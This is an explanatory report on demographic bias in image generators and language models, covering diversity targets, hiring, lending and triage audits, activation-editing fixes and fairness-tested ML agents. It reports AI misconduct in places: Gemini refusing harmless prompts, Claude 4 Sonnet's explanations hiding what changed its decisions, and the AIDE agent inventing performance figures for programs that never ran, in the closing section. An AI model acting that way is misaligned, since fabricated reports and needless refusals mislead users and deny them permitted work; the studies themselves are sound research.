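In July 2022 OpenAI introduced a further change, described in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*. It was intended to make images reflect the diversity of the world's population when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". In an internal evaluation, users were 12 times as likely after the change to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. This figure doesn't show how close the images came to the target, since a rise from 1% to 12% and one from 8% to 96% would both fit it. OpenAI didn't explain the technique in the announcement.

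OpenAI disclosed more about the next version, DALL·E 3, in which ChatGPT rewrites the user's request before the image model receives it. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the people in early images were mainly white, young and female, so the company instructed ChatGPT to describe people more diversely when the user hadn't specified their attributes. For example, "A portrait of a veterinarian" might become a request for a veterinarian of a particular sex and ethnicity.

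This method needs no retraining, but it depends on the rewriting model interpreting the request correctly. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human features to things that weren't human. Added words can also affect the wrong person. In one prompt with a female violinist and a male guitarist, describing the guitarist as Asian made the violinist look Asian too.

OpenAI scored several versions on how well they followed its rules for rewriting. New instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and a second rewriting step raised it as high as 77.1. The company launched the version that scored 64.0 because of trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience. It acknowledged that the resulting mix of people might not match any real culture or region.

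### Fine-tuning and steering

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model. A developer can generate a batch of images for one prompt, estimate each group's share with a classifier, and adjust the model to bring those shares closer to a target. The developer can also add more diverse training examples, as OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to do. Either way, the target becomes part of the model, so changing it takes more training.

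Steering changes how a picture is generated without changing the model itself. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it in steps. At each step, the system can push the picture towards or away from a chosen feature. OpenAI used this in DALL·E 3 to avoid sexual images that the user hadn't asked for. *Fair Diffusion* (2023) applies the same idea to representation. For a target of 50% women, the system could choose "woman" or "man" with equal probability before each image and push towards that choice. The target is easy to change, but only someone who can alter the generation process can use the method.

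### Google's Gemini images

All of these methods can go wrong if the target applies where it shouldn't. In February 2024 Google added image generation to its Gemini app, and three weeks later it stopped the app from generating people. The app had depicted Black and Asian men as founding fathers of the United States, and Vikings as ethnically diverse (Michigan Public, 2025).

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for football players probably don't want only one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts, and that Google had not wanted the app to refuse to depict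 any group.

Raghavan didn't publish the rule, but a simple one shows how the error can arise. Suppose that whenever a prompt describes people without mentioning race, the system picks a race at random for each person, and picks white 40% of the time. That may be reasonable for "a doctor", where the user has left race open. A request for four of the Founding Fathers doesn't mention race either, but they were all white, and the system would draw all four as white in only about 3% of pictures (0.4⁴).

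The system therefore has to work out whether an attribute the prompt leaves unstated can vary before it applies any target. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tests generators on historical events whose participants are known, and proposes adding facts about those participants to the prompt. OpenAI now runs a similar test and reports that the people depicted had the expected attributes 92% of the time with DALL·E 3 and 97% with its successor.

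### Tests of current generators

That successor, the image generator in GPT-4o, came out in March 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two on prompts for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person":

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that gave both sexes in 20 images | 35% | 46% |

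More than half the prompts still produced 20 people of the same sex. OpenAI said that no single balance is correct. But it plans to track progress by entropy, a measure of variety that is highest when every group has the same share, so in practice it is moving towards equal shares. The fall in East Asian faces moved the images further from the makeup of the world's population, which OpenAI had named as its point of comparison in 2022.

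OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (*System Card*, April 2026) and Images 2.5 (*ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, September 2026) contain no test of representation, so evidence on newer models has to come from outside the company.

In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025), the images came from commercial generators in July and August 2025:

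| Occupations | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras, who works for the company whose testing software the study used, concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes. This conclusion fits the first row but not the last, where the share of men was higher in the images than in the workforce. The figures are better described as showing too many men in general. Across all prompts, the share of men ranged from 46.7% for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3, so developers can evidently influence that share.

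Newer versions are not reliably closer to the workforce. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations in which women hold about half the jobs on average:

| Version | Women in the images | Average shortfall against the workforce | Variation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 23.0% | 27.1 points | 9.6 |
| 2.1 | 22.7% | 27.6 points | 12.0 |
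| XL | 19.0% | 31.2 points | 12.0 |
| 3 Medium | 29.9% | 20.4 points | 13.3 |

The last column gives the typical spread, in percentage points, across five neutral phrasings of the same request. The newest version tested came closest to the workforce overall, but its results also varied most with wording, and 98% of its pilots were men. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) shows that a generator can do much better. Women made up 48.4% of the people Ideogram drew for gender-balanced Finnish occupations, against 3.2% for DALL·E 3.

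Small changes in wording can matter more than the choice of version. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, generated 400 images for each of four prompts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The percentages of women were:

| Prompt | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
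| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

About 96% of the people in both models' images were white, and none of the 1,600 people Gemini generated were Black. Google's model showed almost no variety, two years after the Gemini app had shown too much. But Balestrio used the models through developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may give different results.

Prompts that produced more women also tended to produce darker measured skin, though make-up, which the software read as skin colour, may explain part of this. Combinations such as Black women are even harder to check against the workforce, because the official US figures that van der Linden and colleagues used don't report them.

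The language of the prompt is another source of variation. The German word "Arzt" is grammatically masculine, while the English "doctor" has no grammatical gender. *Beyond Content* (2025) isolates this effect by swapping masculine and feminine nouns in otherwise identical prompts, and *SoS* (2026) provides prompts about cultural identities in 14 languages. A developer that has tested a bound only in English has little reason to assume it holds in other languages. Meeting a numerical bound also may not satisfy users. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, found that standard bias measures only partly matched people's ratings of the images.

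Text generators also misrepresent the workforce, but in a different direction. Van der Linden and colleagues studied whom language models write about, not how companies use the models to make decisions about people. On average, White workers were 31 percentage points below their workforce share and Black workers 9 points below, while Hispanic workers were 17 points above and Asian workers 12. Three of the four models made most doctors women. Gemini 2.5 made 78% of engineers women, compared with 15% in the workforce, and 99.9% of housekeepers Hispanic. Van der Linden and colleagues think efforts to increase diversity may have overcorrected gender in some models. If so, those efforts left other stereotypes in place, such as that of the Hispanic housekeeper.

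### Correction or distortion

The Gemini images became a political argument against representational targets. President Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the ways ideology distorts AI. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put accuracy first when users want facts. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

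The case for the order is strong where a target overrides known facts, as it did with the Founding Fathers. It is weaker for prompts such as "a doctor" or "an engineer", where a model without a target may be less accurate. Raising the share of women in Stable Diffusion's images to the workforce level would make them more factual, while raising it to half for engineers would make them less so, although a publisher of children's books might still want that. Whether a target corrects a distortion or adds one therefore depends largely on its reference population, which the order does not specify.

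Critics also find the order vague. Brookings asks what being free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) means in practice, since it presumably can't mean requiring algorithms to discriminate. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings researcher, told Michigan Public that people often blame a chatbot when its answers don't match their own views. Route Fifty's *Trump's order to remove 'woke' AI from government may have 'downstream impacts'* (2025) points to the size of federal purchasing, which could lead companies to change the models they sell to everyone.

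The order's definition covers models that answer in natural language, so it doesn't directly cover image generators, even though its main example is about images. In December 2025, White House budget director Russell Vought issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), in which he told agencies to apply the same guidance to image tools "where practicable". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and the guidance lapses after two years unless the budget office extends it.

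For language models, vendors must supply a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for the vendor's own bias tests and the hidden instructions that shape answers. Those instructions could reveal a rule for rewriting prompts. The guidance sets no numerical limit on representation. Hickok (2026) objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and does little to scrutinize existing contracts. An agency could check representation itself by naming a reference population in the contract and generating a few hundred outputs for each prompt it wants to test.

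## From 2023: language models that make or assist decisions

Language models can be used to assess people as well as describe them. An employer can paste a CV into a chatbot and ask whether to interview the applicant, without collecting data or training a model. Lenders and hospitals can ask similar questions about loan files and patient notes.

An employer that uses another company's language model can't apply most of the earlier methods. The developer chose the training text, usually without publishing it, so the employer has no examples to reweight and can't build a limit on bias into training. It can still monitor its own selection rates, change its instructions to the model or switch to another model. Many organisations may also rely on the same model, so an applicant who faces a bias at one employer may face it again at the next.

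### The paired test

Researchers borrowed their main test for bias in language models from labour economics. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and those with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. To test a language model, researchers submit the same application twice, changing only the name or another sign of group membership, and compare the answers.

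Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 models. GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, chose only the applicant with the White name in 953 pairs and only the one with the Black name in 443. All other pairs got the same answer twice and cancel out, so the gap in callback rates is

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the uneven split. With b and c for the two counts, it calculates

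(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 = 186

If names made no systematic difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

A small gap between groups can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). About 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White one, so the gap was only 3 percentage points. Some of the answers may have changed because of the particular names rather than race. Comparing two names from the same group would show how many.

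How much the gap matters also depends on the overall selection rate. A two-point gap would halve a group's chances if the other group's rate were 4%, but would make little difference if it were 90%. The test covers only the signal the researcher changes, so it can miss bias through proxies such as postcodes. An employer still needs to compare selection rates among its real applicants.

### The first anti-bias prompts

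Early results suggested that a sentence or two of instructions could remove most of the bias. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, tested Claude 2.0, a model from their employer, Anthropic. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage or grant parole, and varied the person's age, race and gender to produce 9,450 prompts.

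The discrimination score measures bias as the difference in the log odds of a "yes" between a given person and a 60-year-old white man. Log odds are ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of a "yes". If the white man had a 50% chance, a score of 1 would mean the other person had a 73% chance.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when the prompt implied them through a name instead of stating them, and the effect of names was not statistically significant for Black people. Tamkin and colleagues suggested that the people who rated answers during training might have had different preferences from the median US voter, or that the model had overgeneralised from training against racism and sexism.

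Telling the model that discrimination was illegal worked especially well, as did telling it to decide as if it had never seen the person's protected characteristics. Each instruction cut the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The new decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer. However, the test used descriptions about a paragraph long, with little of the detail in a real application.

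### Bias that direct questions miss

Developers train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, partly to stop them producing offensive stereotypes. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) examined whether this training also removed prejudice that appears when nobody mentions race. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Each prompt contained a tweet in either African American English or Standardized American English and asked about the person who wrote it. One set paired tweets that had the same meaning in the two dialects.

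The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the tweet was the only evidence, they also chose harsher outcomes:

| | African American English | Standardized American English |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentenced to death for murder, not life | 27.7% | 22.8% |

No court would decide a case on a tweet, so these figures measure prejudice in the models and can't predict real sentences.

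Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with its predecessor GPT-3, which had not been trained on human ratings, to see what that training had changed. They scored the adjectives that each model associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The training raised the average from −0.2 to 1.0 when the prompt named the group, but the average stayed close to −1 when the prompt used the group's dialect without naming it.

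*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) found a similar split across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. It covered eight models, all trained on human ratings. Standard tests suggested that one of them, GPT-4, had almost no bias. On BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different groups, GPT-4 correctly answered that there was too little information in 98% of the ambiguous cases. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported BBQ results in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. A good score shows that a model avoids jumping to a stereotype when it can answer "not enough information", an option that an employer choosing between applicants doesn't offer.

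Bai and colleagues adapted a psychological test of word associations. In one task, GPT-4 had to write "boy" or "girl" next to 14 school subjects. It gave each word to seven subjects. Five of the "girl" subjects were in the arts and humanities, and five of the "boy" subjects were sciences. The bias score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts one:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. The researchers also set decision tasks, such as choosing which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one. GPT-4 tended to suggest the executive job for the White candidate and the secretarial job for the Black one.

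The models showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes in each type of task. The published test statistics imply an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations for word associations and 0.2 for decisions, so the bias in decisions was clear but fairly small. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high when the association score was one point higher.

The differences were smaller when GPT-4 considered one person at a time than when it had to choose between two. Considering people individually, for example, it answered yes to women studying science 91% of the time and to women studying humanities 100% of the time. A bias test that scores CVs separately could therefore miss a problem that appears when an employer asks for a ranking.

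### Realistic details bring bias back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias prompts still worked when the task resembled real hiring more closely. They used 111 real CVs from information technology, changed the names to signal race and gender, and gave every model one of four anti-bias instructions. With the CVs alone, the instructions nearly eliminated bias, as earlier studies had found.

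They then added the employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. Mistral Small, an open model, went from a gap of 2 percentage points in interview rates to 11. For GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, the racial gap depended on the details of the prompt:

| Prompt, always with an anti-bias instruction | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| CV only, answer yes or no | Near zero |
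| With details about Meta, answer yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| With details about Meta, explain before answering | Not measurable |
| As above, but accept only the top 10% of candidates | Gap returns |

Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Phrases about valuing diversity on Meta's page might have explained this, but the gap was about the same after Karvonen and Marks removed them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese CVs and company descriptions, and all five showed the same preference for women despite an instruction to ignore names and gender.

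The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases. Removing names would not eliminate the bias. When anonymous CVs listed membership of an alumni network, the models favoured candidates from historically Black universities over those from predominantly White ones.

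### Editing the model's internal activity

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove information about race and gender from inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If the points for White and Black applicants differ on average, the line between the two averages gives a direction that carries information about race.

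The method works separately at each layer:

1. The researcher runs the model on pairs of short texts that differ only in race, and averages the activations for each group. Karvonen and Marks used the scenarios from the 2023 Claude study, not the CVs they would test on.
2. Subtracting one average from the other gives the direction. The researcher divides each number by its standard deviation, so that numbers that always vary a lot do not dominate, and scales the result to length 1. Call this u.
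3. The position of any activation v along the direction is the product v · u. The researcher finds the position of each group's average and takes the midpoint, b.
4. While the model is reading a CV, the program moves every activation to that midpoint:

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Suppose the two groups' average activations along u are 2 and 6, so the midpoint is 4. If an applicant's activation is at 5.5, the program subtracts 1.5 along u and leaves every other direction unchanged. Every applicant ends up at 4 along u, so later layers can't use this direction to distinguish the groups. The program does the same for gender.

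Moving activations to the midpoint disrupts the models less than setting the position to zero, which left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. In the realistic hiring tests, the midpoint edit usually reduced the gap to less than 1 percentage point and always to less than 2.5. It also removed most of the bias caused by university affiliations, although the direction came from texts that stated race or implied it through names.

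To measure the cost, Karvonen and Marks gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects:

| Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings that had shown no bias, the share of candidates the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. This suggests the edit does little damage to most models, but an academic exam is a rough check. Nobody knew which of the 111 candidates would have done the job well, so the tests can't show whether the edited models chose better or worse people. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) studied a related technique, which pushes activations in a chosen direction, and found widespread side effects across 67 behaviours in three open models. An organisation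 that edits a model should therefore also test it on the task the organisation will use it for.

The edit requires access to the model's activations, so only the developer of GPT or Claude could apply it to those models, not an employer that uses them over the internet. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two genders. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan removed about half of the racial bias in two smaller models but worked poorly when the prompt changed. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the newer method.

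Some independent evidence supports the idea behind it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names, a difference that chance easily explains. Yet the difference between the model's activations for the two groups grew from layer to layer until the last one, where it almost vanished.

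They then scaled this difference up severalfold and added it to the middle layers while the model processed 32 applications with White names that it had approved. At the highest strength, it rejected almost all of them. A difference computed from two sets of names from the same racial group had much less effect. The reverse change, pushing rejected Black applicants towards the White average, produced few approvals. In another model, Qwen2.5-14B, the change worked mainly on approved Black applicants.

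The experiment shows that the model carries information about race that can affect its decisions. The researchers amplified that information far beyond its normal strength, so the experiment doesn't show that it affects decisions in ordinary use. But a change in the prompt or further training might cause it to, so an organisation should repeat its output tests after either.

### Hiring audits in 2026

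Most recent models in the audit by Gao and colleagues favoured Black applicants slightly or showed no racial gap. The task was to decide whether to call an applicant about one of about 6,000 real US job postings. These models had results for both race and gender:

| Model | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.1 points for White names | 1.9 points for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None | 5.8 points for women |
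| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point for Black names | 2.1 points for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points for Black names | 0.2 points for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 points for Black names | None |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None | None |

Here "none" means that the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, four showed no detectable gap, and no model favoured White names. Two of the nine results, including Gemini's, were weak enough that they might have arisen by chance because so many models were tested.

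Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, probably caused by changes in training. But their panel included only one model from 2023. Claude 2.0, released the same year, already favoured women and most non-white groups, so the reversal may apply more to OpenAI's models than to the whole industry. The prompts also asked for a one-word answer and gave little information about the employer. GPT-5.4-mini's result is encouraging, but GPT-4o also looked fair until the prompt became more realistic.

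Other tasks gave different results. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a suitable salary, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the difference was $899.

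Besides the name, the versions used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women, to reflect how people often describe candidates. In a follow-up on 300 CVs that differed only in name, title and pronouns, men received higher pay estimates from three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but from only one of four for the senior expert. Much of the pay gap therefore came from the wording. A model could still favour women for interviews and then suggest a lower salary for them.

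*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) varied the job advert instead of the CV. In six open models, assertive wording in the advert lowered female candidates' scores, while wording that stressed cooperation partly reversed this. Coded exclusionary language lowered non-White candidates' scores by more. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's group, which real CVs rarely include. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) compared models for screening 572 English CVs and found only small biases, mainly through names. It used two names for each group, so the result may depend on those names.

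### Lending and medicine

In lending, an applicant's neighbourhood can affect a language model's decision even when the applicant's name does not. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once with the original neighbourhood and once with a mostly White one with similar incomes in the same metropolitan area, and kept the applicant's finances the same.

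Three of the four models rejected the version from the minority neighbourhood more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York State. Instructions against bias had inconsistent effects. This table gives the average gap in rejection rates, in percentage points:

| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
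|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions, but its reasons for rejection differed by neighbourhood. For New York applications that it rejected in both versions, it cited "Other" in 51.3% of those from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% of those from White ones. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons, and an applicant can't correct or dispute "Other". An audit of approval rates alone would have missed this problem, which became more common across the four models with a general instruction to be fair and obey the law.

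These gaps may be larger than a lender would see in practice. The public data contain no credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. The researchers also used a different prompt format from the one the models were trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. The sample included only applications that real lenders had rejected. Larger commercial models might also behave differently.

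Audits in medicine have also found differences that patients' symptoms don't explain. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) cites a study by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models' recommendations changed with the patient's race, income, housing, and sexual orientation or gender identity, without medical justification. A paired test needs more care in medicine than in hiring, because a patient's age or sex can change the right treatment.

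*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested how urgently GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash judged that patients with identical symptoms needed care. When the prompt stated the patient's economic status, all three changed their answers in a protective direction, based on assumptions about who could get care. Only Gemini Flash responded reliably to a postcode alone. A direct instruction against bias did not remove the effect, and the models' explanations rarely mentioned it.

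### Why the audits disagree

Three of these audits included Llama-3.1-8B, and each reached a different result:

| Audit | What changed | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Name | Job callback | Black names favoured by 3 points |
| Tripathy and Buckmann | Name | Mortgage | No significant gap |
| *Hidden in the Reasons* | Neighbourhood | Mortgage | Minority neighbourhoods rejected 12 points more often |

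All three used the same model, so its age can't explain this. One likely reason is the type of signal. Training on human ratings probably includes many examples about race and gender, which may lead a model to treat a Black name with care or even favour it. It may include far fewer about dialects or neighbourhoods, so older associations with those remain. This would also fit the 2024 results on dialect. The amount of information may also matter, since the mortgage applications with different names included credit scores and those with different neighbourhoods did not.

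Bias also depends on how the question is posed. Models have favoured women when deciding on interviews and men when estimating salaries, and GPT-4 showed stronger bias against minority candidates when it had to assign two people to two jobs. Any claim that a model is biased for or against a group should therefore specify the task and how the group was signalled. An employer should run the paired test with its own prompt, job descriptions and form of answer, and repeat it when the vendor updates the model.

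### When many organisations share a model

A bias that looks tolerable at one employer has different consequences if every employer uses the same model. Suppose everyone applies to the same four employers, and each employer interviews 50% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, which just meets the four-fifths rule.

| | A, at least one interview | B, at least one interview | A, rejected everywhere | B, rejected everywhere |
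|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated decisions | 94% | 87% | 6% | 13% |
| Same model, same answers | 50% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Most applicants get an interview somewhere when employers decide independently, but if all the employers use the same model, anyone it rejects is turned down everywhere, even though each employer still selects the same share of applicants.

Using models from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, and simulated how this would affect applicants when firms chose the same or different models. The 2026 hiring audit suggests that different models can also have similar biases. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links these correlated biases to unequal rates of exclusion from every employer.

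Evidence from real hiring is limited and comes from an older kind of screening software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) studied applicants to employers that used models from the company pymetrics. Some employers shared a model, but very few people applied to two employers with the same one. Among those who made four applications through pymetrics models, 10% were rejected every time. The study compares such rates with the chance that different people, chosen at random, would all be rejected by the same employers. A higher rate for real applicants could come from similar models or from some applicants being less qualified for all the jobs, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the models.

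*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that it isn't harmful in itself for employers to share a decision system, because a single system can combine all the algorithms they would have used separately and perform at least as well, often better. This is a good answer to the claim that shared systems must make worse decisions. But it doesn't help a rejected applicant unless the combined system can give different answers to different employers, for example by using a different algorithm for each application.

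### When an AI agent builds the model

Language models also write the code for other models. An AI agent can take a dataset and a short request, try several designs and return a trained model. A doctor with no programming experience could build a diagnostic tool this way, but might not notice that nobody had checked it for bias.

Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, tested whether two agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, would follow fairness constraints when building a skin cancer classifier. The agents received over 17,000 images with skin tone labels and had to build a classifier that separated malignant from benign lesions. The researchers tested the classifiers on 656 other images, balanced between light and dark skin. They gave four versions of the request, each more detailed than the last, and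 ran each agent seven times on each version.

They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. They measured fairness by the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among the skin-tone groups.

| Request | What AIDE's code did about skin tone |
|---|---|
| Build a classifier | Nothing |
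| Also be fair towards skin tone | Nothing |
| Also keep the AUC gap small | Measured the gap and tried to reduce it in 3 of 7 runs |
| Also consider methods such as reweighting | Measured the gap and tried to reduce it in all 7 runs |

Even the most detailed request did not make the classifiers fairer. AIDE often gave more weight to images of rarer skin tones, but AUC for the darkest skin often stayed close to 50%. Reweighting can't supply the information needed to recognise cancer on dark skin if there are too few images or the model has not learned the right features.

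All the agents' classifiers had an AUC at least 10 points below a panel of dermatologists. They were also less accurate and less fair than classifiers designed by people. One of the human-designed classifiers, trained on data with duplicate and poor images removed, was much fairer than anything the agents built. Its designers chose the final version based on both overall AUC and the gap between groups, while the agents mostly searched for the best overall performance.

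AIDE also produced false reports. When a software fault stopped some of its programs from running, AIDE still described their results and invented performance figures. A user who relied on such a report would have had no sign that the model did not exist. Richter and colleagues fixed the fault before the main tests.

Both agents used OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models are much better at programming, so current agents might do better on the same task. The experiment also covered only one dataset. However good the agent is, the safest remedy is for the organisation to keep a test set that the agent never sees, with enough people from each group, and accept a classifier only if it meets the bound on that set. Someone other than the agent has to run this test, which follows the same principle as the safety test in a Seldonian algorithm.
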